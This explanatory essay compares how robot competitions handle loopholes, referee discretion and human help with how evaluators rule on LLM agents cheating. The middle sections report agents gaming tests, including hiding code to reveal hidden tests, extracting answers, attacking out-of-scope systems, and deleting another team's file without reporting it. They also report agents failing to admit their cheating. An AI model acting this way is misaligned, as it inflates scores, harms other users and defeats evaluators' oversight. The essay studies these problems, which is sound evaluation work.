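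Another rule change discouraged teams from relying on one task their robot does well. In 2025 the league reduced the points for solving further problems of the same category in its extended command test, and the 2026 final uses the same approach. The first problem in a category earns 650 points, the second 350 and any further ones 150 each. A robot that picks up five pieces of rubbish therefore gets 1,450 points for solving them, while one that solves three different kinds of problem gets 1,950. LeroyR liked this method because a reliable robot could keep scoring while the difference in points between one success and none increased.

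The league chose to reward range, which is reasonable for a competition that wants general-purpose robots. The drawback is that the final score is weaker evidence of whether a robot could do any of its chores twice. Repeated success is good evidence of reliability, and a household might prefer a robot that always clears the floor to one that once managed three different chores.

Also in 2025, the league stopped letting teams do other tasks during the time slot for the General Purpose Service Robot test. A team whose robot was bad at unseen commands could no longer use the slot for a task the robot handled better.

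### The car that drove in circles

Competitors can exploit a rule without planning to. The AI Driving Olympics of 2018 invited people to submit programs that steer a small robot car around a model town. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (Zilly, Tani and colleagues, 2019) reports around 2,000 submissions from about 110 users. A server ran each program in simulation and scored it mainly by how far the car travelled. The top five went on to a live final at a machine-learning conference in Montréal.

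One car scored highly for distance although it was only spinning in a circle. Daniele (2023), in *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms*, calls this a degenerate solution that reinforcement learning found because the organisers had specified their metrics poorly. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward, so the competitor may have simply run the training and submitted the result without intending to exploit the metric.

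The published rules define distance as progress along the lane, so driving in circles or on the wrong side adds nothing. The other measures only broke ties, and they would probably not have detected circling anyway. Survival time, for instance, runs until the car leaves the road or hits an obstacle, and a car that turns in a small enough circle does neither.

One of the finalists, Team JetBrains, trained its car with a reward that shows how a designer can rule out spinning from the start:

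reward = current speed × cos(target angle − current angle)

The cosine is 1 when the car points the right way, 0 when it points sideways and −1 when it points backwards. A car that spins at constant speed points in every direction equally, so its rewards cancel out over a full turn. If the reward had been speed alone, the same car would have earned as much as one that drove properly.

The live final provided another check because a judge counted the sections of road that each car crossed, and a spinning car would have crossed none. Even the honest finalists struggled, and most runs covered no more than three sections. The winner crossed 18 in five runs, 12 of them in a single run. Zilly and colleagues suspect that some entries were too closely fitted to the simulator, which would mean that their simulator scores also overstated how well they could drive.

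### How often do LLM agents cheat?

Developers train LLMs with reinforcement learning too, so an agent can learn shortcuts as the spinning car did. Unlike a robot in the arena, which can't get at the referee's score sheet, an agent may also be able to reach its grader, which is often a program on a connected computer, or find the solution to its task on the internet.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its tests of AI agents' hacking ability. In each task, the agent must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, within set limits on what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, to reach the goal by an unintended route. An LLM monitor read the record of every run and flagged suspected cases. The researchers had refined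 the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified.

All five models tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Some agents searched online for solutions, while others attacked systems that weren't part of the task or probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed cases.

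In one run, AISI had misconfigured the task, which made it impossible. The model kept looking for a solution and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

AISI counted attempts, successful or not. For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, the figure covers successful runs. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more involved cheating. If an agent appeared to solve half of such tasks, cheating at that rate would account for eight of the fifty percentage points, which is enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

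METR also collects individual cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention, and 25 of these involve both overstepping the task and some form of deception. The cases show that the problem isn't confined to one kind of test, but not how common it is, since nobody knows how many uneventful runs took place.

### Passing a benchmark without solving it

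If cheating goes unnoticed, it ends up in published benchmark results. NIST, the US standards agency, used an automated tool to search transcripts of agent runs that evaluators had collected for other purposes, and people then confirmed each successful case of cheating that NIST reported. One category is "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the real situation the test imitates. NIST found an example in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which agents repair bugs in real software.

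An agent that looks up the existing repair shows a useful ability to search, but the benchmark's users will read its score as skill at fixing bugs. NIST warns that its figures reflect what its tool could detect, and that the models and numbers of runs differed between benchmarks. The figures are therefore a poor basis for ranking models by honesty, but they show that a benchmark's grader can accept a run that should not count.

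A weak grader can also pass an agent that breaks no rule but hasn't solved the problem. In the earlier calendar example, if the hidden tests check only 2028 and 2032, an agent could pass by adding those two leap years as special cases, but the calendar would still be wrong in 2036. If the task had been to leave a correct program alone, an agent that crashed at the start would also have passed.

Benchmark designers can look for such gaps before they test a model by submitting an agent that does nothing, then one that takes only the easiest steps, and seeing what each scores. Similarly, anyone with the score sheet can work out in a few minutes how many points a household robot could get without handling an object.

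### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The widest recent comparison comes from the security company Gray Swan, which launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that each variant is run five times.

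OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%, while SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9%.

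The design implies at least 125 runs per model. With exactly 125, a rate of 0.8% would be one run, so small differences near the top of the ranking may reflect only a few runs. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether they would have called the same runs cheating.

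That matters because Gray Swan's definition is broad enough to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent did free up the space, so it was more like a robot that clears the table by breaking a plate than one that scores without attempting the task. RoCKIn's referees would have recorded the deletion as a penalised behaviour. If a single rate combines such damage with tampering, users can judge from it how far to trust an agent, but not how far its test scores are inflated.

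The figures from AISI, METR and Gray Swan shouldn't be compared with one another. AISI counted attempts in hacking tests, METR counted cheating among successful runs on long tasks, and Gray Swan averaged over its own scenarios. The same model's rate could be several times higher on one measure than on another.

### Which remedies work?

Narrow rules are the easiest to apply. Once the AI Driving Olympics measured progress along the lane, spinning no longer helped a robot's score, and nobody had to discuss motives. But organisers usually write such a rule only after somebody has found a loophole, and each fix can create another. For example, small rewards for partial efforts encourage weak teams to try, but points of this kind also let a robot get ahead by drawing boxes.

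A general clause covers the unknown cases. AISI's definition of cheating works like one, but it doesn't assume that the model meant to deceive anyone. The reviewer therefore judges the task author's intent, not the competitor's as in RoboCup@Home. The author's intent is easier to judge because the author can state the limits in advance and answer questions later. Some cases are still hard. If an agent is allowed to use the internet and finds a published solution, whether it cheated depends on a limit that the author may never have considered.

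Penalties work only if there's a fair chance of getting caught. Suppose an exploit would bring a team g extra points, the referee notices it with probability p, and a team that is caught gets no points from the run and loses another 500. On average the exploit pays only if

p < g / (g + 500)

The penalty is enough to deter an exploit worth 200 points if referees notice at least 29% of cases, but for one worth 1,000 points they would have to notice two thirds. A fixed penalty therefore deters small exploits better than large ones, which is a good reason for the committee to keep exclusion in reserve. If evaluators only gave a cheated run a zero, an agent that was going to fail anyway would lose nothing by cheating.

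All of these remedies depend on somebody examining the runs. AISI says it reads transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, to check that cheating hasn't inflated the estimate. This checking slows its evaluations, and cheating can spoil a result altogether. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator with a limited budget could sensibly read the successful runs first, since those are the ones that can inflate a score.

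### Can anyone shame a model?

The robot leagues' methods rely on people who care about their reputation and want to come back next year. The 500-point penalty, the exclusion and the embarrassment all fall on the team that built the robot. The equivalent for an LLM agent is the developer, which has a reputation and customers, so similar methods could work even though the model itself has no standing to lose and nobody can usefully ban it.

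Developers also have some control over how often their models cheat. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and concluded that the rate depends substantially on how the developer trains the model. Gray Swan's results are consistent with this. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that better training caused the gap, but it does show that cheating rates can differ widely between one company's models.

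A public ranking puts pressure on developers much as a disqualification puts pressure on a team. InternetUA reports that Gray Swan wants its tracker to help businesses judge the risk of using a particular model, and losing those customers would be a kind of punishment for a developer. The press has treated the results as a warning about more serious work, as in Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA describes some evidence for that worry from Anthropic research, published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

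The objection is stronger on knowledge and speed. A team that programmed its robot to draw boxes knows it did so and can stop the next morning. A developer may not know that its model has learned a shortcut until an evaluator finds it, and then has to retrain the model without being sure which other shortcuts remain. If the developer penalises only the cheating it detects, the model may also learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

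An evaluator also cannot settle a doubtful case by asking the agent, as a referee might ask a team leader. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning that models write as they work was not a dependable substitute. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating. In other cases, a model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

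## What do referees decide that written rules cannot?

However carefully a committee writes its rules, some runs will not fit them, and somebody has to decide what to do. The RoboCup@Home rulebook (Hart et al.) is meant to be as short as possible but specific enough to prevent disagreements. If people still read a rule in different ways, the rulebook leaves the decision to the technical committee and the referees on site. It also gives these officials several powers that depend on judgment even when no rule is in dispute.

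### Stopping a robot

Referees, committee members and the trustees of the RoboCup Federation can all stop a robot without discussion. If a team refuses to stop its robot, the technical committee immediately disqualifies the team from the competition, and the trustees may ban its members for at least a year. The severity makes sense because somebody may get hurt if a referee has to win an argument before stopping a robot. Stopping a harmless robot matters much less, since the team loses one of its tries at a task and usually only the best try counts.

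Referees need finer judgment when a robot touches furniture. A gentle touch is acceptable, but a crash ends the run. A robot may push a chair out of its way on purpose if it clearly announces this and politely asks people not to stop it. The referee may still stop the robot if they suspect danger, so a push that one referee accepts as good problem-solving can end the run under a more nervous referee.

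Applying the 30-second limit on inactivity takes judgment, because the referee must first decide that the robot is making no progress and is clearly not trying to. A robot that stands still in front of a shelf may have crashed, or it may be working out how to grasp a cup. Hart and colleagues let the robot ask for more time, once per test and for up to three minutes, but the team can't ask on its behalf. The referee can then rely on the robot's spoken request instead of guessing what the software is doing.

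If a robot still isn't making "reasonable progress" after people have helped it, the referee may end the test. The rules don't define that phrase, and a definition would be hard to write. A robot that takes two minutes to pick up a fork is doing quite well by the league's standards, but is too slow for someone waiting to eat.

### Ten percent for outstanding performance

In every regular test, the technical committee may also add up to 10% of the maximum score for outstanding performance. The reception test, where a robot welcomes two guests to a party, has a maximum of 1,450 points, so the bonus can be worth 145 points, more than the 100 points for offering a guest a free seat.

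The bonus is for teams that do more than the score sheet requires and show innovative, general approaches. Under fixed points, a robot that can find any free seat scores the same as one whose program works only with the sofa in that arena, and the bonus corrects this. A team that thinks it deserves the bonus should tell the committee beforehand and briefly explain why. This helps the committee distinguish a planned achievement from a lucky accident that the team explains well afterwards. The decision is still entirely up to the committee, and the rule doesn't require it to give reasons.

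The committee has similar freedom over who reaches the final. It may admit more teams than usual if the teams' scores don't differ significantly. This is sensible when a few points could come down to luck, but the rulebook sets no threshold for a significant difference, so the team just below the cutoff may object.

### What would a polite human do?

When no specific rule applies, Hart and colleagues expect the robot to behave as a polite and friendly human would, both in doing the task and in dealing with people. As a rule of thumb, they suggest asking any non-scientist how they would solve the task.

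Referees can judge that a robot shouldn't push between two people who are talking, or park in a doorway while somebody waits to get through, without a written rule for each case. It helps to ask a non-scientist, because roboticists get used to their machines. Somebody who has spent months on speech recognition may find it normal to stand on a mark and shout at a robot, which a visitor would find absurd.

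The rule sets no penalty of its own, so politeness affects the score mainly where the organisers list it on the score sheet. In the reception test, a robot earns 50 points per guest for looking at the person who is talking and 15 for looking where it is going. Other parts of the rulebook rely on the same everyday judgment. A robot setting the table for breakfast must leave "a comfortable amount of free space" around the items. Two objects count as similar if a person would consider them the same kind of thing.

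Manners also differ between countries, and RoboCup moves around the world. The organisers furnish the arena like a typical apartment in the host country, but the referees come from many places and may disagree about how close a robot should stand to a guest.

### How a dispute ends

In RoboCup@Home, a signed score sheet is final, so a team leader who disagrees with a score has to say so before signing. The leader can turn to the executive committee, which supervises the other committees and has the final vote on all decisions within the competition. There isn't much time for this, because the next robot must be ready to enter within a minute of the door closing behind the previous team.

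RoboCupJunior, the league for school students, leaves more room to reconsider rulings. In its Rescue Line event, a small robot follows a black line across a course of tiles and then carries balls, which represent victims, to safety. RoboCup's *Rescue Line Judge Training* (2025) divides the work between senior and junior judges. A senior judge, whom the committee recognises as experienced, stays at the same field all day, has the final say during runs and leads any discussion with the team. Junior judges rotate between fields and learn the job. Keeping one experienced judge at each field should make rulings there more consistent, but it doesn't reduce differences between fields.

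If a team disagrees with its score, the captain writes a comment in a designated part of the score sheet and signs it. Officials review the sheet later and ask the team for video evidence. Nobody may discuss videos at the field, and officials won't look at one unless the captain wrote a comment at the time. The judge's ruling therefore stands for the moment and the event keeps to its schedule, but a clear mistake can still be corrected. But only teams hurt by a mistake have a reason to complain, so no captain will write a comment if a judge awards ten points too many.

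The junior judges' material also covers cases that the run itself doesn't settle. If a robot drives straight on where the line curves, the referee interviews the team, presumably because students aren't allowed to program the course into the robot in advance, and a robot that cuts a corner might be following a preprogrammed route.

### Traffic law as a rulebook

DARPA's Urban Challenge needed far more judgment from its officials. On 3 November 2007, 11 driverless cars, the best of 89 entries, drove through the streets of a disused air base in Victorville, California. Each had three missions totaling about 60 miles. They shared the roads with one another and with 30 Ford Tauruses driven by professionals.

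The robots had to obey California traffic law. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 150 DARPA officials judged them using the 2007 California Driver Handbook. DARPA therefore had detailed rules that legislators had refined over decades and that every official already knew from driving. But legislators wrote those rules for human drivers, who can usually tell whether the driver ahead is waiting, lost or about to reverse.

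DARPA also published its evaluation criteria. According to Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007), they covered basic skills such as staying in lane, stopping at the line and keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. They also covered collisions, excessive delay, leaving a lane to pass and returning to it, queueing, and the order in which cars may cross an intersection. So the organisers had considered most of the situations that later caused trouble, at least individually.

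A chase car followed each robot. The car's driver could pause the robot by radio and release it when the road was safe, or in extreme cases disable it, which cut the engine and forced the team to retrieve it. Other staff along the course noted errors and unsafe driving, and a control centre could stop all the robots at once. According to DARPA, officials then spent the night reviewing the data on each team's infractions and running time, and announced the winners the next morning.

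This separated two decisions that referees often have to make together. The chase driver had about a second to decide whether to stop a car, while the officials who set the penalties for errors had all night and much more evidence. In the qualifying rounds, DARPA had also found a practical way to get the opinions of non-scientists. Human drivers in the traffic sounded their horns to alert the officials if a robot near them drove aggressively.

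### Turning mistakes and pauses into time

Officials converted penalties into extra time, which let them rank the cars by a single number. A team could therefore make up for a bad manoeuvre by driving faster.

Pauses need the opposite correction, because an official may stop a robot just because another is in trouble. DARPA's early rules for the first Grand Challenge, from 2003, already promised the prize for the best "corrected time". In the 2005 race, officials subtracted the time each vehicle had spent paused, according to the Wikipedia article *DARPA Grand Challenge (2005)*. Subtracting this time still isn't quite neutral, because the road may be clear when a paused robot restarts, so the robot never has to deal with the difficulty.

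Waiting in traffic is even harder to correct for. The reporter in The Register's *Living with robots* (2007) watched Cornell University's car stop and start for about 15 minutes, moving an inch or two at a time, until DARPA let the team drive out and reset it. About eight vehicles lined up behind it, including Stanford University's car, which kept its indicator on the whole time. Queueing was part of the test, but the organisers did not set out to measure a 15-minute wait behind a faulty competitor.

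### What the officials had foreseen

By mid-morning almost half the finalists were out. Officials stopped TerraMax, the truck from the desert race, moments before it drove into an old commissary building. They also removed the University of Central Florida's car, Knight Rider, after it left the road and headed for a carport.

Some of the awkward moments came from robots that followed the rules. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), a joint paper by MIT and Cornell, describes several. About an hour into the race, Knight Rider sat motionless at an intersection. Cornell's car, Skynet, waited behind it in a queue of three vehicles. DARPA had banned passing close to an intersection, but Skynet was far enough back. The rules also required cars to switch to a traffic-jam mode if nothing moved for a long time. So Skynet pulled out to pass, and another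 robot turned the corner and drove towards it in the same lane.

Officials paused both cars, released the oncoming one to drive past, and then let Skynet go on. Skynet was now too close to the intersection to get back into its own lane, so it pulled over at the kerb. A third robot, Ben, then came round the corner, and the officials had to repeat the process. The driver of Ben's chase car mounted the kerb to stay well clear of Skynet, although there was enough room on the road. Each rule was reasonable, but none covered a car that starts a legal pass and can't finish it.

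An official had paused the Cornell car by radio. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* includes what is apparently an eyewitness account of the same incident, in which the car pulled out and then "froze". Spectators couldn't see the radio command, so a correct ruling looked like a fault in the robot.

Half an hour later, officials caused a near miss themselves. Knight Rider had become separated from its chase car, with Ben in between. Officials paused Knight Rider in the right-hand lane and expected Ben to pass on the left. But Ben had already checked that the right lane was free and begun to move into it, where Knight Rider was now stationary. Officials paused Ben just in time. A car that stops without warning is a new hazard in traffic, even though pausing a robot seems cautious.

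### The MIT and Cornell collision

The best-known incident took place about four and a half hours into the race. Skynet had driven into an intersection, stopped, and reversed almost to the line it had come from. Its software had detected an obstacle that wasn't there. The software had also drawn the lane too narrowly around a sharp turn beside concrete barriers, so it repeatedly calculated that the car couldn't get through.

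MIT's car, Talos, came up from behind. It should have queued behind Skynet's chase car, but a bug had made the lane three metres wider on its internal map, so it drove past on the left. At the stop line it checked for approaching traffic, found none, and set off around Skynet.

Talos treated an object as moving only if it went faster than 3 metres per second, because slower readings were often false. Skynet started forward again at about half that speed, so Talos treated it as stationary and didn't predict where it would go. Skynet ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane boundary on Skynet's map. Talos then turned right to get back into its lane, directly into Skynet's path.

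By then, an official could do little. According to the logs, Talos's software lost its safe path 550 milliseconds before contact and began an emergency stop. DARPA's pause command came 150 milliseconds later. Talos was still moving at 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, when the cars touched. Both had only minor scrapes.

DARPA separated the cars and let them resume, and both finished. Only six cars finished, so a rule that removed any car involved in a collision would have reduced the number to four. It would also have removed Talos about an hour and a half before it met Skynet, when Talos collided with another robot, Caroline, which left the race shortly afterwards.

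DARPA's criteria covered collisions, passing and precedence at intersections, but they could hardly have covered a car that reverses away from an imaginary obstacle while another overtakes it in an imaginary lane. Fletcher and colleagues write that neither car drove in a way that would seem sensible to a human driver. They list seven contributing factors, four in Talos and three in Skynet. Finding them took both teams' logs and a detailed study, and the officials on the road who let the cars continue had neither. But the officials only had to decide whether the cars were damaged and could continue safely, which didn't require knowing who was at fault. Dividing a time penalty fairly between the teams would have been much harder.

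### Is discretion worth the trouble?

The main argument for discretion is that referees can handle situations the rules didn't anticipate. The Urban Challenge produced several such situations within six hours, with only 11 robots. A longer rulebook would have helped a little, but many of the problems came from combinations of ordinary events, and there are too many combinations to write a rule for each.

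Referees can also use discretion to protect a good robot from a bad rule. In the simulated stage of its later Robotics Challenge, DARPA allowed the Chief Judge to modify the rules at any time. The *VRC Rules* invite teams to report any rule that stops them from demonstrating an innovative solution. But a team that had built its robot around the old rule might see a change as more of a risk than a protection.

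The most obvious objection to relying on referees is that they can be inconsistent. The Register's reporter couldn't understand why Cornell's team got to reset its car when TerraMax's did not. There may well have been a good reason, since Cornell's car was stuck while TerraMax was about to hit a building. But the reporter didn't know the reason, and DARPA's account of the day doesn't mention the reset.

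Without a record of reasons, outsiders can't distinguish a sound ruling from a careless one. In the 2005 qualifying event, DARPA judged vehicles by their time, the obstacles they passed without contact and the gates they drove through. It didn't reveal how much each counted, and *DARPA Grand Challenge (2005)* notes that the final ranking may have been partly subjective. DARPA's own pages conflict even on which car crossed the finish line first in 2007. One has Stanford's car a minute ahead of Carnegie Mellon University's, and another has Carnegie Mellon's ahead by 19 minutes. The cars had started one by one, so the 19 minutes may be the difference in running time rather than in arrival time.

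Favouritism is a particular worry in a small league where everyone knows everyone. Members of the RoboCup@Home technical committee can belong to competing teams, so a member whose team is nominated for an award, such as best poster or best human-robot interface, may not vote on it. For the poster scores, every team supplies one juror, and the organisers discard the highest and lowest scores before averaging. With twelve teams, they divide the remaining total by nine, which implies that they also exclude the score from a team's own juror.

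The rule on the 10% bonus has no such bar on voting, although the bonus, unlike a poster award, counts towards the ranking. A bar would be easy to add. The fair-play rule applies to teams while they referee, but it's hard to prove that a referee was slightly too generous to a friend.

A better record would help with all of these problems. For each disputed ruling, the referee could write two or three sentences on what happened, which rule applied and why. The score sheet already has a box for remarks. After a few seasons, the league would have a collection of precedents, and a new referee could look up how others had treated a robot that pushes a chair without announcing it. Writing reasons takes time during a busy event, but only a few runs are disputed.

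### Rulings on an agent's run

People who evaluate LLM agents have to make the same sorts of rulings, usually under much easier conditions. They can read the transcript of a run the next day, reread it, and give it to a colleague who hasn't heard the first opinion. Only an agent that can affect real systems needs someone ready to stop it immediately, and a person might be too slow, judging by the 400 milliseconds before the MIT and Cornell collision.

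One common ruling is to withdraw a broken task. In the test that AISI had misconfigured, for example, the agent couldn't have succeeded honestly, so an evaluator would learn nothing about its ability from a failure. An evaluator should withdraw such a task for every model, including those already tested. Suppose a model solves 57 of 100 tasks and five turn out to be impossible. Without them its score is 57 out of 95, or 60%. If the evaluator corrects only this model's score, the model unfairly gains three points on its rivals. This can happen innocently, because evaluators mostly look for faults in a test when a result surprises them.

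Cheating is harder to rule on, and METR's evaluations show how much can depend on the ruling. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. By June 2025, METR was reporting increasingly clear cases of models cheating on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A robot team that breaks the fair-play rule likewise gets nothing for the run.

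In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In others it extracted source code that contained the expected answers. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, and Vaughan (2026), in *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial*, gives the results:

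| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the measurable range |

Depending on the ruling on cheating, the highest estimate for the same model and the same runs is more than twenty times the lowest. That is a far larger effect than correcting a mistake in METR's statistical model had in 2026. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

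Suppose an agent makes 100 runs at tasks of a certain length. It solves 40 honestly, fails 40 and cheats in 20. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs (40 of 80), and 60% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so the ruling on cheating determines whether tasks of this length fall within the horizon or beyond it. According to Transformer, METR's tasks take people a day at most, so an estimate of 71 hours also depends on extending the curve well past the longest task. This helps explain why the upper limit is as high as 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

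Each way of handling a run that used a loophole assumes something about what the agent would have done without it. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the agent couldn't have solved the task honestly, which will sometimes be unfair. Discarding the run assumes that agents cheat equally often on tasks they can and can't solve. If they cheat more on the ones they can't, discarding removes mostly runs that would have failed and makes the agent look better than it is. Counting the run as a success rewards the agent for finding a loophole in the test.

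Counting cheating as failure is the best default for a ranking, because someone who asks for working software and gets a trick hasn't got what they asked for. The agent's true figure could be higher than 11.3 hours, but it could also be lower, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement and stresses that the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating (METR, 2026).

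Evaluators can close a loophole and run the same task again, which a robot referee can rarely do. They then see what the agent does without the loophole instead of assuming it, but this works only if the agent doesn't find another one. They can also compare a result with tasks that people have scored by hand. METR did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and its time-horizon estimate of 2 hours and 42 minutes broadly matched the hand-scored results.

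Evaluators can also lack independence. In return for giving METR sensitive information for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI required that its communications and legal team review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top, and the post was unflattering to OpenAI, but no robot league would let a team approve the referee's report. A developer has good reason to check a report for secrets, and it may know of a factual error the evaluator missed. For errors, the junior league's procedure would be enough. The developer could attach a signed objection with its evidence, and the evaluator could publish it next to the ruling.

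## How should human help count?

Referees also have to decide how much a success should count when someone helped the robot. An intervention is any human help or correction during a run, including a reset, in which people return the robot to an earlier position. If organisers banned interventions, they couldn't see how a robot that got stuck at the first door would handle the tasks beyond it. But if they ignored interventions, nobody could tell from the score how much the robot had done by itself. DARPA and RoboCup@Home both allow help but penalise it, DARPA mainly in time and RoboCup@Home in points.

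### Operators on a bad connection

DARPA set up its Robotics Challenge in response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. According to the robotics news site Robohub, radiation shielding and power cuts had disrupted communication with the robots that entered the site. DARPA wanted better "supervised autonomy", in which a person gives the robot goals and checks its progress while the robot works out the details. It hoped non-experts could supervise a robot this way, even over a slow and unreliable connection.

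At the Finals in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, each of the 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks worth one point each. New Atlas lists them: drive a small car, get out, open a door and go through it, close a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a drill, cross or clear debris, climb stairs, and carry out a surprise task, which on the first day was flipping a switch. DARPA kept the exact details of the course secret so that teams couldn't program the robots' movements in advance. Each team had two attempts and the better one counted, with time breaking ties.

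The operators sat away from the course. Once a robot entered the mock industrial building, its connection slowed to about the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem, with occasional faster periods, according to Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session*. DARPA also planned interruptions of up to a minute.

DARPA deducted no points for remote control, but the bad connection slowed teams that relied on it. If operators had to direct every movement, their robot would stand still whenever the link failed. A robot that could complete a whole step by itself lost much less time. On MIT's team, an operator might click on the tool the robot should use, and the robot did the rest. According to Popular Science, more frequent input might have got the job done faster, so autonomy probably wasn't the best strategy for every step, even with the bad connection.

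The operators also belonged to the teams that had built the controls. The Finals therefore tested how well a robot worked with the people who knew it best, whereas DARPA's aim was for non-experts to supervise the robots.

### What the operators did

In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) studied how human operators helped their robots. Twenty teams let the researchers watch operators in their control rooms, and observers followed all 23 robots on the course. The researchers divided each task into smaller steps and classified these by how complex the movements were. They measured attempts, times and critical incidents, then compared the results with how each team controlled its robot.

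Teams tended to do better if they divided the work between operator and robot according to what each could do, combined data from several sensors, and let the operator view that data from different reference points. These are correlations among 20 teams that also had different robots and budgets, so they don't prove that a better display would have raised any team's score.

Operators caused failures too. Members of WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, later collected many teams' accounts of what had gone wrong. They concluded that the most cost-effective way to improve a robot's performance was to reduce operator errors through practice and software that detects mistakes. More human involvement was therefore not always an advantage, and counting commands would have been a poor way to measure help.

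### Ten minutes for a reset

If a robot fell and couldn't get up, its team could lift it and put it back at the start of the task, but DARPA added ten minutes to the team's time. According to New Atlas, this reset simulated sending in a second robot to replace the first. A rescue service might well have a spare robot but would need time to send it in, so a penalty in minutes makes sense.

Losing ten minutes of the hour to a reset hurt slow robots most. The winner, South Korea's KAIST, completed all eight tasks in 44 minutes, so it could have had one more reset and still finished in time if it repeated the task in under six minutes. Most robots needed more than an hour to attempt all eight tasks, so each reset was likely to make them miss a task at the end.

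CHIMP, a robot from Carnegie Mellon's own team, Tartan Rescue, fell on the first day with its legs jammed in a doorway. Over several minutes it moved one limb at a time and got up. Its operators did some troubleshooting, but nobody touched it. The fall had damaged its right hand, so it used its left for the drill. It completed all eight tasks in 55 minutes and 15 seconds. If getting up took less than about five and a quarter minutes, a reset would have pushed it past the one-hour limit.

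CHIMP was the only robot able to right itself after a fall, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015). It earned no extra points for getting up and only avoided the penalty for human help. IEEE Spectrum reports that people used a gantry to lift the other robots that fell on the first day, which the rules allowed even though the spirit of the competition favoured robots that could recover alone. IEEE Spectrum expected more robots to try to get up by themselves on the second day, when teams had less to lose.

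MIT's robot earned a point by falling across a finish line, because the task required only that it cross the line. The referees judged the outcome and penalized the recovery separately, so they did not have to decide whether a fall counts as walking through a door.

DARPA didn't penalize teams for its own faults. On the first day, an overloaded circuit cut communications between teams and robots for 15 minutes. Officials restarted the tasks and gave teams back the lost time.

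### Who did well without help?

At the Finals, 19 of the 23 teams scored at least one point, and ten scored more than half the points available. Only three of 16 teams had scored more than half at the Trials in December 2013, even though they had much more help. They had half an hour for each task, could reset between tasks, and had constant contact with their robots. The robots also had safety tethers and power cords, which DARPA removed for the Finals. Because the tasks and timing changed too, the difference in scores doesn't measure how much less help the robots needed.

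WPI-CMU scored 14 of the 16 points available over the two days, without a fall or a reset. Only KAIST, the Florida team IHMC and Tartan Rescue reached eight points on either day, so WPI-CMU must have scored seven on each day. It finished outside the top six because only the better day counted and other teams with seven points were faster. Tartan Rescue came third, although it couldn't repeat its first-day success.

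That ranking is correct under the rules, but someone choosing a robot to send into a damaged reactor might prefer WPI-CMU's. DARPA converted each reset into minutes, so a ranking by points and time doesn't show which robots needed resets. The number of resets should be reported next to the score, even if it doesn't change the ranking.

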